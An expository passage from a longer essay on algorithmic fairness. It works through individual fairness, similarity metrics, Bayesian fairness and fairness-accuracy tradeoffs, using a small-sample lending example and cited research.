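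Like Basu's threshold for belief, the calculation protects people less when they are rarer exceptions. If 999 of every 1,000 women at the conference were recruiters, and a mistake still did 10 units of harm in total, finding out a woman's job would be worth only 0.01 units. Yet the one developer would meet the same mistake almost everywhere. The conference essay therefore favors ignoring gender there, however many of the women are recruiters. Better statistics cannot settle whether that is right, because it depends on whether we should minimize total harm or give priority to the person who bears most of it.

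The fact that a trait is unchosen is a weaker reason not to judge people by it. Nobody chooses their age or natural immunity, but it can be reasonable for a clinic to use either. Judging people by what they have chosen can also be unfair. Scholes points out that if an employer rejects smokers, a smoker who applies must quit, lie, admit to smoking or refuse to answer, and so loses some control over their private life. Unchosen traits are important because people usually can't escape them, so one employer after another can make the same mistake about the same person. This happens far more with race and sex than with age.

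Institutions have stronger duties than individuals, although the conference shows that individuals can do similar damage without an institution organizing them. An institution applies one rule to many people, so its mistakes can fall on the same group every time. The conference essay gives the example of a hiring test that passes every competent man but only half of competent women. If 100 competent men and 100 competent women apply, the test wrongly rejects a quarter of the applicants, and all 50 of those rejected are women.

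A large employer can discover this by comparing results for men and women. A small firm may have too few applicants for this comparison, and a person at a conference keeps no records. Institutions can also arrange for better evidence before they need to judge anyone. Cohen's organizers had only a head count to use against the spectator because they had not issued tickets.

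## A lender who must treat similar applicants alike

Competent women who fail a biased hiring test can complain that they were as good as the men who passed. In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) turned this kind of complaint into a mathematical rule called *individual fairness*, which requires a decision maker to treat similar people similarly.

It needs a scale that gives the distance d(x, y) between any two people x and y. A distance of 0 means that they are alike in every way that matters to the decision, and 1 means that they are completely different. Let M(x) stand for the chances that a decision procedure gives person x of each possible outcome. The procedure is individually fair if, for every pair of people,

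D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here D measures how far apart two sets of chances are. When a lender can only approve or reject, D is the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If two applicants are 0.1 apart on the scale and one has a 0.8 chance of a loan, the other's chance must be between 0.7 and 0.9.

The rule concerns chances of approval because a sharp cutoff would usually break it. An applicant just above the cutoff is certain to be approved and one just below is certain to be rejected, however similar they are. An individually fair lender must instead let the chance of approval rise gradually and use a lottery for applicants in the middle. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, mentions the related objection that a principle like this would forbid useful cutoffs, such as a minimum driving age.

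### Different forecasts, equal chances

Suppose a lender has made only five loans. Three borrowers from group A repaid and two from group B defaulted. With the infant's uniform priors, the lender puts the chance of default at 0.75 for the next B borrower and 0.20 for the next A borrower. Two people then apply who differ only in group. If the scale treats group as irrelevant, the distance between them is 0 and the lender must give them the same chance of a loan.

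The lender does not have to change its forecasts. In Dwork and colleagues' framework, the lender can express any beliefs through a *loss function*, which measures how bad each outcome would be for each person. The lender then looks for the procedure with the lowest expected loss among those that obey the rule. The forecasts can affect which permitted procedure the lender chooses, but they can't justify giving the two applicants different chances.

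This separation of belief from action depends on what the rule covers. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, applies the rule to risk scores. On that reading, a lender that gave these applicants scores of 0.75 and 0.20 would break the rule before rejecting anyone.

To see what the rule costs the lender, suppose a repaid loan earns $200 and a default loses $300. The lender expects to make 0.8 × $200 − 0.2 × $300 = $100 on a loan to an A applicant and to lose $175 on a loan to a B applicant. The table shows the lender's most profitable procedure for two pools of applicants who differ only in group.

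| Applicants | Distance between groups | Best permitted procedure | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A, 1 B | No rule | Approve A, reject B | $100 |
| 1 A, 1 B | 0.1 | Approve A with a chance of 0.1, reject B | $10 |
| 1 A, 1 B | 0 | Reject both | $0 |
| 9 A, 1 B | No rule | Approve every A, reject B | $900 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0.1 | Approve every A, and B with a chance of 0.9 | $742.50 |
| 9 A, 1 B | 0 | Approve everyone | $725 |

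When the groups are the same size, equal treatment means nobody gets a loan. Fleisher uses a similar case, a college that rejects every applicant, to argue that treating similar people similarly is not enough for fairness, since qualified applicants can still complain. When B applicants are rare, equal treatment gets them loans and costs the lender $175.

That cost is an expectation based on five loans. If B borrowers actually default only 20% of the time, approving everyone in the larger pool earns $1,000 on average, and the rule has prevented a mistake. The cost also depends on the prior. A lender that starts from Beta(1, 9) forecasts default rates of 0.25 and 0.08 after the same five loans, so both applicants are worth approving and the rule costs nothing.

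### Fair to individuals, unequal between groups

A simpler rule, *statistical parity*, requires equal approval rates for the two groups. Dwork and colleagues object that a hostile lender could satisfy it by approving the best A applicants and the worst B applicants, then cite the B applicants' defaults as a reason to stop lending to group B. Individual fairness prevents this because it requires the lender to give the best B applicants nearly the same chance of approval as similar A applicants.

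But individual fairness allows large gaps between groups that differ on the scale. In Dwork and colleagues' example, a minority makes up 10% of the population. The scale, which tracks credit scores, puts 90% of the minority and 10% of the majority in a low-scoring cluster far from the rest. A lender that advertises its better loan only to the high-scoring cluster can be individually fair while showing it to 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. If the lender had to satisfy both individual fairness and equal rates between groups in full, it would have to treat practically everyone the same.

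Dwork and colleagues therefore offer a compromise that keeps the individual rule within each group, requires equal rates between groups and relaxes the limits on pairs from different groups. They say this makes sense when distances between applicants from different groups are less reliable than distances between applicants in the same group. A lender that has barely dealt with one group is in that position. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of fairness are not fundamentally opposed and that their apparent conflict rests on a misconception.

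### Who decides who is similar?

Somebody has to define the scale that measures how similar two applicants are. Dwork and colleagues want it to express the truth about who is similar for the task or, failing that, the best approximation "as agreed upon by society". They imagine that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organization might propose it. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) replies that what makes two people similar is contested, and that the phrase "agreed upon by society" obscures this. According to *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018), defining the scale itself seems to require solving a difficult fairness problem.

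The obvious scale for a lender is the risk of default. On that scale, the two applicants in the first pool are 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55 apart. The lender is then allowed to approve the A applicant with probability 0.55 and always reject the B applicant, so group statistics affect the decision again through the scale. The distance also depends on the lender's prior. It shrinks to 0.17 for the lender that started from Beta(1, 9), and to about 0.11 for one that started with a credence of 0.05 that group matters. A lender that started with a harsher view of B borrowers could therefore be allowed to treat them worse.

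Eva makes a more general version of this objection. To build a scale from the traits that predict default, the lender needs a second algorithm to choose and weigh those traits, and that algorithm may be unfair too. Checking it by the same rule would require another scale, and so on. Several algorithms may also be equally accurate but rely on different traits, and so give different results about which applicants are similar.

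Leaving group membership out of the scale solves only part of the problem. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) points out that education, zip code and taste in music can correlate with membership in a protected group. Eva asks how strong a correlation has to be before a trait should be excluded. A scale can also be so permissive that the rule hardly restricts anything. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that people can manipulate individual fairness when it applies to predicted scores, and argues that some scales make it very weak.

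Some researchers would accept risk as the measure of similarity. Sharad Goel argues in a talk abstract, included in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness (Sharad Goel's two talks at Columbia next week)*, that it is often preferable to treat similarly risky people similarly, using the most accurate estimates available. He warns that formal requirements, such as ignoring race or equalizing error rates, can harm the groups they are meant to protect. Treating applicants according to estimated risk is reasonable for a lender with good records of both groups, but if the lender has made only two loans to group B, even the most accurate estimate available may be poor.

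### Ways to find a scale or do without one

Dwork and colleagues reply that lenders and colleges already use scales, such as credit scores and combinations of grades and test results. They want these scales made public so that people can criticize and improve them. Publication would force a lender that counts group membership to say so, though it would not show which scale is right. Fleisher objects that choosing the relevant traits already requires a moral judgment, so the rule can't define fairness. Fleisher still recommends it as one of several tools for detecting unfairness once someone has made that judgment. In one of Fleisher's examples, two applicants to a college are only 0.01 apart on a scale that ignores family wealth. The college's program gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.7, a gap twenty times what the rule allows.

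Another approach is to learn the scale from people. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, shows how to approximate the scale by asking a human "fairness arbiter" a limited number of questions about a sample of individuals. The arbiter must know the field and have no explicit biases. Fleisher objects that arbiters may have implicit biases, which would then become part of the scale. They may also apply different standards to different cases, as Cao and colleagues' participants did with doctors and butchers.

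The lender in the example may not need a complete scale. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026), a review, describes a counterfactual version of individual fairness, which compares each person with an imaginary copy who differs only in a sensitive attribute and limits how far the two predictions may differ. If the limit is zero, the lender must treat the two alike, and nobody has to decide how much a year's employment counts against a missed payment. But this version does not protect a B applicant whom the lender rejects because of a zip code. Fleisher also objects to a similar method because it would rule out using group membership to correct for past disadvantage.

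*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), a thesis, uses *maxmin fairness*, which needs no scale. A lottery is maxmin-fair if nobody's chance of a good outcome can rise without lowering the chance of someone who is no better off. If the lender has money for one loan and could give it to either of two applicants, each gets a 0.5 chance. Their chances would be the same even if one had repaid ten loans and the other had defaulted on ten, unless the lender had already excluded the second.

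Eva prefers a test called *base rate tracking*, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to equal the difference between their expected base rates. The test catches a lender that exaggerates a known difference. It is less useful when the only evidence about the base rates is the lender's own five loans, because scores of 0.75 and 0.20 exactly match the base rates estimated from those loans.

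Research in 2026 has not removed this difficulty. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) reports that the problem of finding a scale has prevented widespread adoption of individual fairness, even in personalized medicine. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (October 2026) also observes that the principle is usable only once someone has specified how to compare people. Other researchers have extended the idea to decisions made one after another. *Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) cites work from 2025 on better ways to measure individual fairness and on training methods that guarantee it, though any guarantee that relies on a scale depends on the quality of that scale.

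### Weighing unfairness across the whole posterior

A lender can have an agreed definition of fairness and still not know whether its decisions meet that definition. Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Bayesian Fairness* that the lender should consider how unfair a procedure would be under every set of statistics that might be true, and weight each possibility by its probability. Their measure compares groups rather than pairs of people. A procedure is *balanced* if group membership makes no difference to the chance of approval among people who would repay, or among people who would default.

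Let θ stand for one possible set of true statistics and β for the lender's posterior over all of them. Let u be the lender's utility and f the departure from balance. The lender should choose the procedure that maximizes

∫ [(1 − λ) E_θ(u) − λ E_θ(f)] dβ(θ)

The expression in brackets is the expected utility minus the expected unfairness if θ is true. The integral averages this expression over the posterior. The number λ, from 0 to 1, sets how much fairness matters.

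A simpler method averages the possible statistics into one best estimate and measures unfairness there, but unfairness to one group can then cancel out unfairness to the other. Suppose the lender can either approve people who have an employer's reference or approve people who have proof of income. Among people who would repay, it thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, 80% of group A and 40% of group B have a reference, and in the other these percentages are reversed. In both, 65% of group A and 55% of group B have proof of income. Suppose also that each procedure has a utility of 0.70, λ is 0.5, and unfairness is the gap in approval rates among people who would repay.

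| Approve people with | Gap at the best estimate | Average gap over the posterior | Value at the best estimate | Value over the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A reference | 0 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Proof of income | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

A lender that uses the best estimate chooses references, because 60% of each group appear to have one. This choice is certain to create a gap of 40 percentage points between the groups, although the lender does not know which group will suffer. If the lender used the whole posterior, it would choose proof of income instead.

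The lender could instead require perfect balance no matter which statistics are true. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the only way to meet this requirement may be to ignore all information about the applicants, for example by approving everyone or drawing lots. This can happen even if a more useful balanced procedure exists for each possible set of statistics taken separately. They therefore minimize average unfairness instead of requiring it to be zero.

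They compared the two methods on artificial data, with eight possible sets of statistics and up to 100 observations. Over ten runs, both methods achieved about the same utility, but the Bayesian one was less unfair. Its advantage grew with λ and disappeared as the data made clear which set was true. They then trained both methods on the records of 6,000 criminal defendants to predict who would reoffend within two years, and tested them on another 1,214. The methods did equally well when only accuracy counted, but the Bayesian one did better when fairness counted too.

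In a final experiment, the decision maker saw what a defendant did only after releasing them, just as a lender learns whether someone repays only after approving the loan. The Bayesian method did better in this experiment even with λ at 0. That result is relevant to any lender that learns only from its own loans, but the experiment did not involve lending, and none of the procedures it compared planned more than one step ahead. The Bayesian method also depends on the prior, so a lender that wrongly gives the true statistics almost no probability will give almost no weight to the unfairness they imply.

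### What fairness costs in accuracy

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* (Panero, Wit and Scutari, 2026) examines a different constraint, a limit on the share of the variation in a model's predictions that comes from sensitive attributes such as race and sex. A limit above the share already present in the data had no effect, but tightening it below that share made predictions less accurate. In one set of simulations, where sensitive attributes were weakly correlated with the other predictors, the share was about 0.3. When the correlation was stronger, the share was above 0.5, and every limit tested, up to 0.5, reduced accuracy.

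Panero and colleagues also found in simulations that a model could meet the limit at its best estimate even when the posterior probability that it was more unfair than the limit was above 0.5. Someone who wants to be confident of meeting a legal limit therefore has to aim below it, which further reduces accuracy. Using records of 5,855 criminal defendants, they could not distinguish a model limited to 0.2 from one limited to 0.5. Some combinations of race and sex in those records had only two people, the same number as the lender's B borrowers. They report that Bayesian methods remain rare in research on fair algorithms.

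The usual conflict between accuracy and equal treatment can also disappear when a person makes the final decision. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) models someone who starts with an exaggerated belief about the difference between two groups and then sees a computer's prediction. Suppose a loan officer thinks that 10% of A borrowers and 30% of B borrowers default, when the true rate is 20% for both. A separate prediction of 20% for each group would give the officer a reason to doubt the gap, while a single prediction of 20% for borrowers in general would not.

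Gillis and colleagues tested this by asking people to estimate others' scores on a math test. Participants who saw average scores for men and women combined estimated that women did worse, although women had in fact done better. Among those who saw separate averages, there was no detectable difference between estimates for men and women. The results were preliminary. Most of the error came from misjudging how education relates to math performance in each sex, not from rating women below men with similar profiles. But the results show how a lender that hides group statistics from its loan officers could make their decisions less accurate and less equal.
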